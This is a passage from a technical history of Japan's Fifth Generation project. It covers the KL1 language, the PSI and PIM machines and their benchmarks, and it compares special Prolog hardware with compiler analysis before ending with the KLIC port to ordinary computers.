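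Programmers therefore get synchronisation without having to write it. After nine months as a visiting researcher, Stickel praised KL1 in *Report on ICOT* (1992) for making synchronisation errors easy to avoid. According to ICOT's *Parallel Inference System*, the language also separates what a program means from how the machine runs it, which makes it easier to rearrange work among processors.

KL1 gave up Prolog's automatic search. Prolog can run its version of `join` backwards to find every way of splitting a list. Given the result but not the first list, the KL1 version waits forever for that list. Even where KL1 can choose a clause, it never goes back to try another. Programmers have to write any search themselves, for example by starting a separate process for each possibility.

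KL1 was also slow at first. Manuel Hermenegildo, a researcher at the University of Texas, visited ICOT in 1988 and found that KL1 ran slower than Prolog. He argued in *Research on Parallel Logic Language Implementation and Architecture at ICOT* that this should not happen on most machines, since KL1 was in many ways the lower-level language. KL1 was slower partly because ICOT had designed its existing processors for Prolog. But suspending and restarting calls also takes time, and KL1 creates more work for the garbage collector because it does not backtrack. When Prolog backtracks, it can immediately free the memory it has used since its last choice.

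### The PSI workstations

ICOT's first machines were single-user computers for writing and running Prolog programs. Their name, PSI, stood for Personal Sequential Inference machine. Mitsubishi and Oki manufactured three models, whose details come from Van Roy:

| Model | First operational | Clock rate | Machines shipped | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI-I | December 1983 | 5 MHz | more than 100 | – |
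| PSI-II | December 1986 | 5 MHz, soon 6.45 MHz | more than 500 | 3 to 4 times the PSI-I |
| PSI-III | late 1990 | 15 MHz | more than 200 | 2 to 3 times the PSI-II |

The PSI machines had much in common with the Symbolics 3600. They relied on microcode, and each 40-bit word had 32 bits for a value and eight for a tag. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *【Mitsubishi Electric】 MELCOM PSI*, the tag recorded a variable's type and whether it had a value yet. ICOT wrote the operating system, SIMPOS, in ESP, a version of Prolog with object-oriented features. SIMPOS had windows and many programming tools. Van Roy thought the PSI-I's main attraction was its 80 megabytes of memory, a huge amount at the time, rather than its speed.

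Much of the improvement from the first model to the second came from a better way of running Prolog. The PSI-I originally used an interpreter, a program that works through the source program step by step. In 1983 David Warren published the Warren Abstract Machine (WAM), a set of simple instructions into which a compiler can translate Prolog. Programmers later wrote a WAM system for the PSI-I, and it ran twice as fast as the interpreter on the same hardware. The PSI-II's higher clock rate added another factor of 1.3. Together these account for a factor of about 2.6, so the rest of the new hardware contributed at most another factor of 1.6. The PSI-III had almost the same design as the PSI-II, but its clock was 2.3 times as fast, which is enough to explain most of its gain.

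### Multi-PSI

Work on parallel computing started with machines that ICOT assembled from PSI processors. The second version of Multi-PSI linked 64 PSI-II processors in a two-dimensional grid. Each processor had its own 80 megabytes of memory and filled eight circuit boards. Because the processor already existed, the engineers had to design only the network hardware from scratch, and software researchers got a parallel machine years before the final prototypes were ready.

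William Dally, a computer architect at MIT, saw the project in late 1988 and described it in the Office of Naval Research Far East's *Scientific Information Bulletin* (1989). He could not get figures for how long it took to send a message between processors or switch between tasks, but had the impression that such operations took 50 to 500 microseconds. He put the speed of a PSI-II at 300,000 logical inferences per second. At that speed, a processor could have performed 15 to 150 inferences in the time one of these operations took, so sending a task of only a few inferences to another processor would have made the program slower.

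Programmers therefore had to divide their programs into large enough pieces and keep all the processors busy. To help with the second problem, Multi-PSI let the programmer place tasks on an imaginary plane, and the system could change which processor was responsible for each part of the plane while the program ran. Dally considered this load balancing the machine's main innovation, but also an example of a narrow solution that suited only ICOT's kind of language. Overall, he found ICOT's hardware well engineered but short of new ideas. Hermenegildo thought accessing data on other processors was probably the biggest bottleneck, and that reducing it should be the main research problem on Multi-PSI.

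### The five Parallel Inference Machines

The final prototypes were the five Parallel Inference Machines, or PIMs. ICOT built several designs to compare them, and all of them used the same language. Their specifications come from ICOT's *Outline of 5 modules of PIM*. A processing element is one processor with its supporting circuits, and a cluster is a group of elements that share memory.

| Model | Processing elements | Arrangement | Instructions | Cycle time |
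|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIM/p | 512 | 64 clusters of 8, hypercube network | RISC with macro calls | 60 ns (design) |
| PIM/m | 256 | separate memories, grid network | microcode | 65 ns |
| PIM/c | 256 | 32 clusters of 8, crossbar switch | microcode | 50 ns (design) |
| PIM/k | 16 | one cluster with two levels of cache | RISC | 100 ns |
| PIM/i | 16 | two clusters of 8 | several operations per instruction | 100 ns (design) |

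ICOT reached its target of 1,000 processing elements only by counting all five machines together, for a total of 1,056. When Dally visited, it still planned to build a single machine with 1,024. ICOT also stated that the design would give adequate speedup with about 1,000 processors, but it never had a machine large enough to test this.

PIM/m, the successor to Multi-PSI, used PSI-III processors and could run Multi-PSI's software. The largest machine, PIM/p, differed more from Multi-PSI. The eight processing elements in each cluster shared 256 megabytes of memory, for a total of 16 gigabytes across the machine. The designers hoped to avoid Multi-PSI's main weakness by letting elements in the same cluster exchange data through this memory, which involved much less overhead than sending messages.

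Elements that share memory each keep copies of recently used data in a cache, a small fast memory, and a copy becomes outdated if another element changes the original. In PIM/p, every cache monitored the connection that all eight elements shared. When one element changed an item, the others marked their copies as invalid and fetched the new value if they needed it.

The clusters were connected as a six-dimensional hypercube. Each of the 64 clusters can be labelled with a six-digit binary number, from 000000 to 111111, so that two clusters are linked only if their labels differ in exactly one digit. Each cluster therefore has six neighbours, and a message can reach any other cluster in at most six steps, because each step changes one digit of the label. Linking every pair of clusters directly would require 63 links per cluster.

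PIM/p's processors were RISC designs with tags and other added hardware for KL1. They had a dedicated instruction for dereferencing, which logic languages do constantly. When unification makes two unknown variables equal, the system can store the address of one in the other. Several such steps produce a chain of addresses, which the processor has to follow to the end to find the value. For more complex operations, PIM/p had macro calls, which quickly ran short stored sequences of instructions and did some of the work that microcode did in a PSI.

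Researchers disagreed about how specialised this made the machine. Dally called ICOT's work highly specialised to logic programming. Hermenegildo, looking at the same plans, expected the PIMs to run parallel versions of Prolog, C and Lisp quickly too, because he considered them essentially general-purpose. ICOT described PIM as both a general-purpose machine and an inference machine. The designs support Hermenegildo's view of the hardware, since most of PIM/p was caches, shared memory and a network that any parallel program could use. But ICOT supplied only KL1 and an operating system written in it, so in practice users had to program the machine in KL1.

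### How fast was PIM/p?

ICOT measured KL1 in reductions per second. A reduction replaces a call with the body of the clause that the system has chosen, so it is roughly the KL1 equivalent of one logical inference. By ICOT's figures, one element of PIM/p or PIM/m performed 300,000 to 600,000 reductions per second. Multiplying by 512 elements gives:

- 512 × 300,000 ≈ 154 million reductions per second
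- 512 × 600,000 ≈ 307 million reductions per second

ICOT's headline figure for the full machine was about 250 million reductions per second, or 488,000 per element. ICOT equated this to 3.6 billion instructions per second, or about 14 instructions per reduction. At the planned cycle time of 60 nanoseconds, each reduction would take about 34 cycles, so an average instruction would take between two and three cycles.

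If a reduction counts as an inference, 250 million is within the original target of 100 million to 1 billion LIPS, and Stickel accepted that ICOT had reached the lower figure. But ICOT seems to have calculated the total by multiplication rather than by timing a program on all 512 elements. It also measured each element's speed on the `join` program above, which is usually called append.

Append is about as easy a test as KL1 has. The program is a loop of two clauses, so its instructions fit in the cache. Its input is ready from the start, so no call has to wait. Each element can join its own lists without sending anything to the others. A real application also has to divide up its work, exchange data and collect garbage, and some elements may sit idle while others finish. In *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines*, Kumon and Hatazawa (1994) compared KL1 systems using append and a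 program called life, and found that the two programs behaved quite differently.

Even on append, KL1 did not use the processors' full speed. The PSI-III ran Prolog two to three times as fast as the PSI-II, which suggests 600,000 to 900,000 LIPS if Dally's figure for the PSI-II is right. The same processor in PIM/m performed at most 600,000 reductions per second in KL1. The comparison is rough because the tests differed, but it agrees with Hermenegildo's complaint that KL1 was slower than Prolog.

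### What ran on the machines

Multi-PSI and all the PIMs used the same operating system, PIMOS, which ICOT wrote entirely in KL1. Managing memory and tasks centrally would have held up hundreds of processors, so PIMOS distributed this work through a hierarchy. It could also isolate a group of tasks in a "shoen", so that a failure in the group did not bring down the program that had started it. Dally found PIMOS closer to a logic-programming environment than to an ordinary operating system. Stickel was more impressed, and considered PIMOS and its predecessors a massive demonstration that logic languages were suitable even for low-level systems programming.

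ICOT presented its applications at a conference in Tokyo in June 1992. ICOT's *International Conference on Fifth Generation Computer Systems 1992 Demonstrations* (1992) lists 20 systems besides the machines and their system software. Seven helped to design electronic circuits, for example by placing components on a chip or routing the wires between them. Two dealt with biology. One lined up the similar parts of several protein sequences, and the other looked for motifs, short patterns that recur in related proteins. Others analysed language or generated written arguments.

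HELIC-II, a legal reasoning system, shows what ICOT meant by knowledge processing. ICOT's *A Parallel Legal Reasoning System* gives an example in which Mary abandons her four-month-old son Tom on the street in winter. Bill finds Tom and starts driving him to a police station, but has an accident on the way. Wrongly believing that Tom has died, Bill leaves him on the street, where he freezes to death. The rule for manslaughter by negligence does not define negligence, so HELIC-II searched its old cases and found one in which Jane had deserted the unconscious Ken without checking his condition. It inferred by analogy that Bill had been negligent, and the rule-based part of the system could then use this conclusion.

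HELIC-II ran more than 50 times as fast on 64 processing elements as on one. Comparing a new case with many old ones is easy to divide among processors, because each can take a share of the old cases. *The Role of Massive Parallelism in Parallel Inference Applications* (Nitta and Wong, 1993) reported that this matching took about 70% of the running time with only 50 old cases in the system. It also reported that adding more cases slowed the matching down, which was a problem because a practical system would have needed far more than 50.

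A program that played the board game Go gained much less. One processor managed the game and chose the moves, while the others did local searches, such as checking whether a group of stones could be captured. In six positions from professional games, four processors made the program 3.2 to 3.7 times as fast, but sixteen made it only 5.1 to 7.5 times as fast. A version for a single processor won two games and lost three in a tournament of Go programs. Nitta and Wong judged it stronger than a beginner but considerably weaker than an average player.

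ICOT's best results came from MGTP, a theorem prover. Researchers used it to study quasigroups, which can be written as square tables in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column. A typical question is whether a table of a certain size can also satisfy a given equation. MGTP splits the problem into cases, such as one for each symbol that might go in a particular cell, and abandons a case as soon as it finds a contradiction. If every case fails, no such table exists. *Automatic Generation of Some Results in Finite Algebra* (Fujita, 1993) reports work on seven such problems, several of them previously unsolved.

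This search suits a parallel machine very well. As ICOT's *Model Generation Theorem Prover, MGTP* explains, one processor splits the problem until there are more cases than processors, then hands them out. Each of the others works through its own cases without passing any on, so the processors communicate little. Hasegawa (1994) reported a speedup of more than 200 times on PIM/m with 256 processors. Stickel wrote that a PIM with 256 processors took three hours to solve an open problem that would have taken one such processor a month.

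That version of MGTP also happened to avoid KL1's main weakness, its lack of built-in full unification. Whenever the prover matched two expressions, at least one contained no unknowns, so it could use KL1's built-in one-way matching. A second version handled problems in which both expressions could contain unknowns. For this, ICOT had to write full unification, which Prolog has built in, as a KL1 program, and Stickel reported that this slowed the prover significantly. Researchers also needed many experiments to find a good way to distribute the work, but they eventually got nearly proportional speedups on a set of difficult test problems from Argonne.

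All of these speedups compare many elements with one element of the same machine. They show that ICOT's researchers could divide up a problem, but a program that is slow on one processor can still have an excellent speedup. Hermenegildo proposed the tougher standard that a parallel system should at least run faster than competing sequential systems of comparable cost. ICOT's application reports seldom made such comparisons. One exception is in the *Report on ANU/ICOT Cooperation*. A prover that combined two versions of MGTP ran about four times as fast on a single PSI-III as Otter, an American theorem prover written in C, ran on a Sun SPARCstation 1. But the two programs searched for proofs differently, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference in speed came from the hardware.

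## How much speed did Prolog hardware add, and how did compilers make up the difference?

ICOT's figures combine the effects of its processors, compilers and parallel programs, so we can't tell from them how much the special hardware sped up Prolog. Two other projects measured this directly. In Munich, the European Computer-Industry Research Centre (ECRC), which the computer makers ICL, Bull and Siemens had founded in 1984, designed the Knowledge Crunching Machine (KCM). At the University of California, Berkeley, the Aquarius project designed a series of Prolog processors that ended with the VLSI-BAM. Both groups worked out how much time each added feature saved. Together, the features made Prolog 1.60 times as fast on the KCM and 1.70 times as fast on the VLSI-BAM. By 1990, a new compiler had sped up Prolog by more than that on an ordinary processor.

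### How the WAM runs a clause

Both machines grew out of the WAM, Warren's instruction set for compiled Prolog. It has few instructions, but each can involve a lot of work. The second clause of the list-joining program is a good example:

```
join([Item|Rest], List, [Item|Joined]) :-
    join(Rest, List, Joined).
```

Suppose a program calls `join` with the lists [1, 2] and [3], and an unknown variable for the result. The compiled code goes through these steps:

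1. Check the type of the first argument and jump to the matching clause. A non-empty list leads straight to this one. If the argument were unknown, either clause might match, and the program would have to save its registers in a "choice point" so that it could return and try the other clause.
2. Copy the list's first item, 1, and the address of the rest, [2], into registers.
3. Check the third argument. If it were already a list, the program would compare its first item with 1. Because it is unknown, the program builds a new list cell, puts 1 in it, leaves its second part as a new unknown variable, and makes the result point to the cell.
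4. Jump back to the start with [2] as the first argument and the new variable as the third.

Designers built hardware for the operations that recur in these steps, most obviously branching on tags. Before a program can read a value's tag, it must dereference the value by following a chain of addresses. These chains are usually short. In measurements cited in Van Roy's survey, two-thirds had no links to follow and nearly all the rest had one, but the program still has to check for links.

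Programs also have to record which variables to make unknown again when they backtrack. They store the addresses of these variables on a stack called the trail. When a variable receives a value, the program needs to store its address only if the variable is older than the latest choice point, because backtracking discards newer variables. The program therefore compares addresses to decide whether to store the variable's address.

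### What each hardware feature gained

Siemens built the KCM, and the first prototypes ran in July 1988. The machine was an add-on processor for a Unix workstation, and each of its 64-bit words held a 32-bit tag and a 32-bit value. Van Roy thought it was probably the most sophisticated Prolog machine of the late 1980s. His survey lists the gain from each feature:

| KCM feature | Gain in speed |
|---|---|
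| Branching on the tags of two values at once | 23.1% |
| Instructions whose effect depends on stored flags | 11.4% |
| Dereferencing | 10.0% |
| Trail | 7.2% |
| Loading terms | 5.7% |
| Saving and restoring choice points | 2.3% |
| Total | 59.7% |

The largest gain came from a circuit that used the types of two values to choose which of 16 places in the microcode to jump to. It calculated the destination during the last step of dereferencing, so the branch added little time. The flags recorded conditions such as whether the program was reading an existing list or building a new one, so the same instruction could do either without a separate test.

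Berkeley's first Prolog machine, the PLM, ran the WAM in microcode and executed a few small programs in 1985. The group later put it on a single chip. But the PLM's complex instructions were hard for a compiler to optimise, so the VLSI-BAM had an ordinary RISC core with some additions for Prolog. It needed a third as many cycles as the single-chip PLM to run the same program, and Van Roy attributed this gain to better compilation.

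| VLSI-BAM feature | Gain in speed | Share of active chip area |
|---|---|---|
| Fast branching on tags | 18.9% | 1.6% |
| Moving two words to or from memory at once | 17.1% | 1.9% |
| Using tagged words as memory addresses | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Multi-step and conditional instructions | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| Constants with built-in tags | 7.9% | 2.2% |
| Detecting arithmetic overflow | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| All features together | 70.1% | 10.6% |

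A 1990 paper by Bruce Holmer and colleagues describes the method behind this table. The project's leader reprinted the paper in the project's final report (Despain, 1992, in *Research in the System Architecture of Accelerators for the High Performance Execution*). The researchers removed one feature at a time, replaced the instructions that needed it with the best sequence of simpler ones they could find, and counted the extra cycles in a simulator. The gains don't add up to 70.1% because the features affect one another.

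The averages come from only four programs of 100 to 1,000 lines. Across all 16 programs in the study, the total gain ranged from about 12% to 106%. A database query that mostly multiplies and divides integers gained the least, and a program that places eight queens on a chessboard gained the most.

Some of the gain also depended on where the designers put the tag. The VLSI-BAM kept it in the top four bits of a 32-bit word, so each address included a tag that the memory system had to handle. The chip did this with a translation table, which took up nearly half of the area added for Prolog. Without the table, programs needed extra instructions to remove the tag.

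When the Berkeley compiler later produced code for Sun's SPARC, an ordinary RISC processor, it put the tag in the lowest two bits. To follow an address whose tag was 1, the program loaded the word at that address minus one, and the SPARC's load instruction could do the subtraction without taking extra time. A different choice of tag would therefore probably have recovered much of the 10.3% without special hardware.

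Holmer and colleagues had a commercial reason to keep the additions small. Prolog processors, like Lisp machines, risked selling too few units to keep up with the latest chip technology. But if the Prolog features took up only a tenth of a chip, makers of ordinary processors might be willing to include them in their own products.

### Removing the checks in advance

In 1986, researchers at IBM Japan broke WAM instructions into simpler operations and passed them through an ordinary optimising compiler. This made several small programs four times as fast. Van Roy called it the first demonstration that fast Prolog did not require special hardware. But the compiler relied on the programmer's hints about which arguments were inputs and which were outputs.

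Around 1988, Andrew Taylor and Van Roy independently started work on compilers that could find this information automatically. Taylor's was Parma, and Van Roy's was Aquarius, the compiler for the VLSI-BAM. Both used global analysis, in which the compiler examines the whole program before it runs.

The compiler does this by running the program on descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. In arithmetic, for example, the product of two positive numbers is positive whatever the numbers are. For Prolog, useful descriptions include "contains no unknown variables" and "a new variable that nothing else refers to". The compiler follows the calls from the program's entry points, updating its description of each argument, and repeats this until the descriptions stop changing. If different calls supply different types of value, it uses a broader description that covers them all. The program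 may then keep some unnecessary checks, but it still gives the right answer.

The naive reverse program always calls `join` with two complete lists and a new variable for the result. Aquarius discovered this and could leave out most of the work in the WAM version:

- The first argument is never unknown, so the program needs no choice point. It only has to test whether the list has another cell.
- The lists need no dereferencing.
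- The result is always a new variable, so the program doesn't have to dereference it, check its type or consider the trail. It builds the next cell and stores its address.

On the SPARC, the main loop had ten instructions. Two read from memory, two wrote to it, three tested the tag and jumped back, and three copied or adjusted addresses.

Analysis helped Parma more than Aquarius. On programs of 100 to 1,000 lines, it made Aquarius's code 1.2 times as fast and Parma's 2.1 times as fast. On smaller programs the figures were 1.5 and 3.0. Parma kept more detailed information, including the types of values inside lists and structures, so it could remove many type checks that Aquarius had to leave in.

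Taylor also measured how much speed individual parts of Parma's analysis added. Information about chains of addresses added 14%, and information about the trail added 8%. The KCM's hardware support for address chains and the trail had added 10.0% and 7.2%, respectively. Knowing the types of lists and structures added another 22%, and recognising new variables added 12%.

The Berkeley figures already included the effect of Aquarius's analysis, which had made some of the hardware unnecessary. The VLSI-BAM's dereferencing instruction gained 4.5% on average but nothing on naive reverse, because the compiler had removed all the dereferencing from that program. The instruction for recording variables on the trail gained only 0.7% on average. But together the chip's features made naive reverse twice as fast. The two largest contributions came from hardware for creating and using tagged addresses,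 work that analysis does not eliminate. The SPARC version did this work mostly with ordinary additions and its lower tag bits.

### Ordinary processors against Prolog processors

Van Roy measured how much faster each system was than DEC-10 Prolog, the first Prolog compiler, which David Warren completed in 1977. He used five small programs by Warren, including naive reverse. The overall score is a harmonic mean, which gives the most weight to the programs with the smallest gains. The last column below adjusts this score to a clock rate of 20 MHz, assuming that speed rises in proportion to clock rate.

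| System | Processor | Clock (MHz) | Naive reverse | Overall | Overall at 20 MHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM | Prolog | 10 | 19 | 11 | 22 |
| PSI-II | Prolog | 6.45 | 41 | 16 | 50 |
| KCM | Prolog | 12.5 | 83 | 32 | 51 |
| Aquarius on VLSI-BAM | Prolog | 20 | 270 | 72 | 72 |
| Quintus 2.5 | SPARC | 25 | 33 | 12 | 10 |
| SICStus 2.1 | SPARC | 25 | 39 | 17 | 14 |
| Aquarius | SPARC | 25 | 120 | 29 | 23 |
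| Aquarius | R3000 | 25 | 180 | 71 | 57 |
| Parma | R3000 | 25 | 330 | 140 | 112 |

The R3000 was a commercial RISC processor from MIPS. With Aquarius, a workstation built around it was about as fast as the VLSI-BAM, at 71 against 72. But the workstation had a faster clock, and at equal clock rates the VLSI-BAM would be about 1.3 times as fast.

That is lower than the 1.70 that Holmer and colleagues had measured, largely because of the query program. This program mostly does arithmetic, and the R3000 ran it faster even after adjusting for clock speed. The VLSI-BAM was 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast as the R3000 on each of the other four programs, and without the query program it would be about 1.6 times as fast overall. The hardware therefore gave roughly the advantage its designers had claimed, even over a different processor.

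Parma scored 140 on the same type of processor at the same clock rate, twice Aquarius's score. The two workstations were different models, which may explain some of the gap. But the better compiler seems to have added more speed than the VLSI-BAM's special hardware did. Even at equal clock rates, Parma on the R3000 would be about 1.6 times as fast overall as Aquarius on the VLSI-BAM. The two would be almost equal on naive reverse, but Parma would be 2.4 times as fast on one of the other programs.

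Van Roy concluded that better analysis lessens the need for hardware support. The table supports this in a practical sense, since a buyer with Parma did not need a VLSI-BAM. It doesn't show how much faster the same hardware would have made Parma's compiled code, because nobody seems to have run Parma on a Prolog processor. The hardware would probably still have added some speed, as it did for naive reverse.

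Differences between ordinary computers mattered just as much. Aquarius was 2.4 times as fast on the R3000 as on the SPARC at the same clock rate. The R3000 version was a later release, but Van Roy also pointed out that the R3000 machines had faster memory. He expected memory speed to remain important for Prolog because its programs follow so many addresses, and he saw no coming compiler technique that would change that.

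### Larger programs

Van Roy warned that these scores show only trends and do not apply to large programs. Many developers had tuned their systems to the five test programs, above all to naive reverse, which is why its scores are so much higher than the averages. Large programs also spend more of their time in built-in operations, such as sorting or taking structures apart. Developers usually write these operations in a lower-level language, so better compilation of Prolog does little to speed them up.

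The analysis also becomes less effective as programs grow. Aquarius could describe 89% of the arguments in small test programs but only 56% in larger ones. Van Roy's thesis, *Can Logic Programming Execute as Fast as Imperative Programming?*, reported that Aquarius was about five times as fast as Quintus, a leading commercial system, on a representative set of programs. After adjusting for clock rate and special hardware, Van Roy found an average advantage of 6.7 times on small programs and 3.8 times on larger ones that made heavy use of built-in operations. On the largest, a 4,801-line program, the advantage was 2.5 times.

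The thesis also compared Prolog with C on an ordinary MIPS processor. Aquarius ran the function-calling benchmark TAK in 1.2 seconds, against 1.6 for optimised C. But it took 2.8 seconds to sort numbers that C sorted in 1.4. The C program rearranged an array in place, while the Prolog program built a new list and used two words of memory for each number. Van Roy's results show only that Prolog could compete with C on some programs.

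### Which Prolog systems people used

Few Prolog users had a compiler as good as Aquarius or Parma in 1990. Both were research systems, and Aquarius was not released publicly until April 1993. On a SPARC workstation, users were more likely to have Quintus, which scored 12, or SICStus, which scored 17. The KCM scored 32, still well ahead of both, so special hardware fell behind the best research compiler before it fell behind the compilers most people used.

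Unlike the WAM, analysis never became a standard part of Prolog systems. Van Roy later wrote in *Implementation of logic languages* that a WAM-based system was very easy to build but about ten times slower than an imperative language such as C. Aquarius and Parma had shown how to close the gap, but only with quite complex compilers, and by then nobody was maintaining Aquarius. Körner and colleagues found that the WAM was still the standard for Prolog compilers in 2022.

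Interest in building Prolog processors nevertheless faded after 1990. Van Roy (1995) attributed this to rapid improvements in compilers and ordinary hardware. The hardware probably mattered more to most users, because it made their existing Prolog systems faster without any new compiler analysis. The KCM was only 1.9 times as fast as SICStus on a SPARC workstation, a lead that a generation or two of faster workstations could erase.

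## What happened when the Fifth Generation software moved to ordinary computers?

### The evaluations of 1992

ICOT presented its finished machines at a conference in Tokyo in June 1992, when fast workstations were already ending interest in Prolog processors. During the conference, it held a closed workshop to collect opinions on the project. ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) lists 21 overseas guests and describes them as scientists who had cooperated with the project and encouraged it. Many had built their careers on logic programming, so their criticisms probably deserve more weight than their praise.

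One of the guests, WAM inventor David Warren, questioned in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* whether ICOT had been wise to put so much effort into special hardware, because commercial computers improve so quickly that they soon overtake it. He wrote that advanced RISC processors already equalled or beat the PSI machines for both Prolog and languages like KL1. He also thought that if someone moved ICOT's software to commercial multiprocessors, such as the Sequent Symmetry, those machines could come close to the PIMs.

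Warren gave no measurements, but Van Roy's scores support the claim for the PSI-II, which scored 16 overall, against 17 for SICStus on a SPARC workstation. The PSI-III was two to three times as fast as the PSI-II, which implies a score of 32 to 48. SICStus scored far below that on every workstation Van Roy listed, though the Aquarius research compiler reached 71 on an R3000. So in 1992 most Prolog users would have needed a better compiler, or a faster processor than those in the table, to match the newest PSI.

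Haridi and Sundstrom, in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, thought ICOT was not flexible enough to follow the shift from dedicated AI machines to general-purpose hardware. Researchers around the world were building dedicated machines when ICOT designed the first PSI, but the shift was clear from 1985. ICOT's plan fixed the length of the project and the machines it had to deliver, and Haridi and Sundstrom judged that ICOT spent most of its last four years building prototypes of technology it had already worked out. They would have liked ICOT to find out what an ordinary RISC chip needed to run symbolic languages well, which might have been only some support for tags. Holmer and colleagues were pursuing much the same idea at Berkeley.

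The special hardware also kept other researchers from using ICOT's software. ICOT gave some machines to outside laboratories, but Haridi and Sundstrom reported that the recipients made little effective use of them. By 1992 the software was free, but Gallaire pointed out in *Report on FGCS Project* that few people had a computer that could run it. Gallaire, who had directed ECRC, the European laboratory behind the KCM, in its early years, was disappointed that the technology was so little used after ten years.

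Other guests defended the hardware. In *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, Tärnlund thought the PIM was good enough to justify the project's focus on parallel inference machines, and that Japan's strength in hardware made it an excellent place for such experiments. But he accepted that ICOT could have obtained several of its results with more off-the-shelf equipment, which would also have shown that others could repeat them.

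Tick, who had spent a year at ICOT, wrote in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) that most foreign researchers saw the lack of commercially competitive hardware as the project's main failure. He replied that Japanese companies had no experience designing microprocessor architectures when the project began, and that they gained some by building the PIMs. But he conceded that they would presumably have learned as much from a more conventional design.

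Warren had doubts about the hardware, but he judged the project a considerable success. When it was announced, the best Prolog systems ran at about 40,000 LIPS. ICOT had reached its target of 100 million, a 2,500-fold increase. Warren's other main objection was that KL1 was too low-level for most users, because it had no built-in search, and too high-level to be an efficient foundation for other languages. Like Hermenegildo, he also wanted ICOT to compare its applications with the best conventional alternatives. Warren, Haridi and Sundstrom all urged ICOT to move its software to ordinary computers.

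### Translating KL1 into C

ICOT moved the software to ordinary computers in a two-year follow-on project that began in 1993. Takashi Chikayama, who had designed KL1 with Ueda, explained why in *Parallel Basic Software* (Chikayama, 1994). He wrote that ICOT had built many experimental features into the PIMs without giving their cost enough thought. The machines' only high-level language was KL1, so they could not run existing programs in other languages, and newcomers had to learn an unfamiliar operating system. In *呼んでも君は振り向いてくれない* (roughly, "You never look back when I call"), Chikayama and Fujise (1998) stated more bluntly that the designers of Multi-PSI and the PIMs had disregarded the ratio of cost to performance.

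The new system, KLIC, translates a KL1 program into C. The computer's own C compiler then turns the result into machine instructions. ICOT used only standard features of C and Unix, so KLIC could run on almost any workstation and would benefit whenever someone improved a C compiler. By November 1994 the part that runs programs on one processor worked on computers from seven manufacturers, including Sun, DEC and Hitachi, and on PCs.

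Ordinary processors cannot handle many tag bits efficiently, so KLIC uses only two. It stores data in words of at least four bytes and starts each word at an address divisible by four. The last two bits of every such address are therefore zero, so KLIC can use them to hold a tag. As with Aquarius on the SPARC, an ordinary load instruction can cancel out the tag.

Two bits can distinguish only four types, so KLIC puts many of the others into a general category called generic objects. Each generic object has its own routines for operations such as copying, so the garbage collector can move an array by calling its copying routine, without knowing how the array is stored. Programmers can add new types in the same way, including types written in C. ICOT had found the PIM software very hard to modify because the methods for parallel execution were built into its core, and Chikayama concluded that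 ease of modification should come before raw speed.

KLIC still ran about twice as fast as SICStus Prolog on a set of standard benchmarks, although SICStus generated machine code directly. Much of the advantage came from KL1's lack of backtracking, which Prolog has to support. Chikayama acknowledged that KLIC programs were slower than programs written directly in C, and thought that closing the gap would take more compiler analysis.

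### Running KLIC on the PIM itself

When a program runs at different speeds on a PIM and a workstation, the cause could be a difference in special processor features, clock rate, memory or software. ICOT removed most of these differences by moving KLIC's single-processor core to PIM/p, where it could compare KLIC with the original KL1 system on the same processor.

The original system used PIM/p's special features for KL1, while KLIC used only the simple, RISC-like instructions that a C compiler produces. On average, the two performed about equally well.

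Chikayama had not expected this result, and suspected three reasons for it:

- The original system was ready to share memory with the other seven processors in its cluster, while KLIC was not. A system that shares memory needs extra precautions so that two processors don't change the same variable at once.
- The original system tried to recover memory continuously. Each address had a bit recording whether anything else might refer to the same data. If nothing did, the system could put the memory on a list of free space as soon as the program had finished with it. PIM/p's hardware made the bit itself cheap to maintain, but managing the lists cost much more than taking the next unused stretch of memory, which is what KLIC did until it needed a full garbage collection.
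- Each address took up 64 bits in the original system and 32 in KLIC, so KLIC made better use of the cache.

For these reasons, the test did not measure the value of the special hardware alone. Similar features had made Prolog 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast on the KCM and the VLSI-BAM. If PIM/p's features sped up KL1 as much, the original system must have lost about as much speed through its support for parallel work, its free lists and its larger addresses. Only the first of these slowdowns is unavoidable on a parallel machine. A KLIC that had to share memory would also have been somewhat slower, but Chikayama did not estimate by how much.

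ICOT also improved the original system, more than doubling its speed during the follow-on project without changing the machine. This was a bigger gain than Prolog got from all the special features of either the KCM or the VLSI-BAM.

KLIC was much slower than the original when a call had to suspend and wait for data. KLIC got much of its speed by inserting the code for common operations directly into the program, which made the program large. To save space, each section of a program had only one point from which it could call the code that handles interruptions, whether the interruption was a suspended call, a garbage collection or an outside signal. Sharing that one point made suspension considerably slower.

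KL1 programs synchronise by suspending calls, so this could have been a serious weakness. Chikayama found that only a few applications suspended calls often. But the test used one processor and included no parallel work. Programs spread over hundreds of processors have more reasons to wait for data, and ICOT had built the PIMs to run such programs.

Chikayama concluded that ICOT's original implementation must have been reasonably efficient if it could match KLIC, which was faster than other logic-programming systems on Unix machines. That is a fair argument for the quality of the original software, but a weaker one for building a special processor. A buyer who needed only one processor would have gained nothing on average from PIM/p's additions.

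### Communication between machines

The parallel version of KLIC caused more trouble on ordinary computers. The PIMs had their own networks, which KL1 could use directly. Commercial machines generally passed messages more slowly, and the operating system added delay, so ICOT had to redesign some of its software to communicate less. On the PIMs, for example, many applications kept shared data in a table managed by a single process. The new version spread the table over all the processors and let each one keep copies of the entries it used.

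Kumon and Hatazawa tested this part of the system with small programs that communicated a lot. KLIC sent its messages through PVM, a free library that lets a group of computers work together. Kumon and Hatazawa found that KLIC's performance between machines depended entirely on PVM's.

Another problem, besides the delay, was that a processor would not notice a request for data unless something interrupted it. When a KLIC program sends such a request, the processor holding the data is probably busy with its own work. KLIC interrupts it with almost no overhead. Every program regularly checks whether it has reached the limit of its free memory and needs to collect garbage. When a message arrives, KLIC sets this limit falsely low. The next check fails, and the routine that would normally start a garbage collection finds the message and handles it.

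For this to work, the computer has to report that a message has arrived, and Chikayama and Fujise found that most commercial systems did not. PVM and MPI, another common message library, were designed for programs that wait for each message. PVM could send a separate signal, but the signal might arrive before its message, and Unix could merge several signals into one, so a program that relied on them would miss messages. On some systems, KLIC had to check for messages at timed intervals. On others, it checked after a set number of reductions, which typically added four instructions to the few dozen in each reduction.

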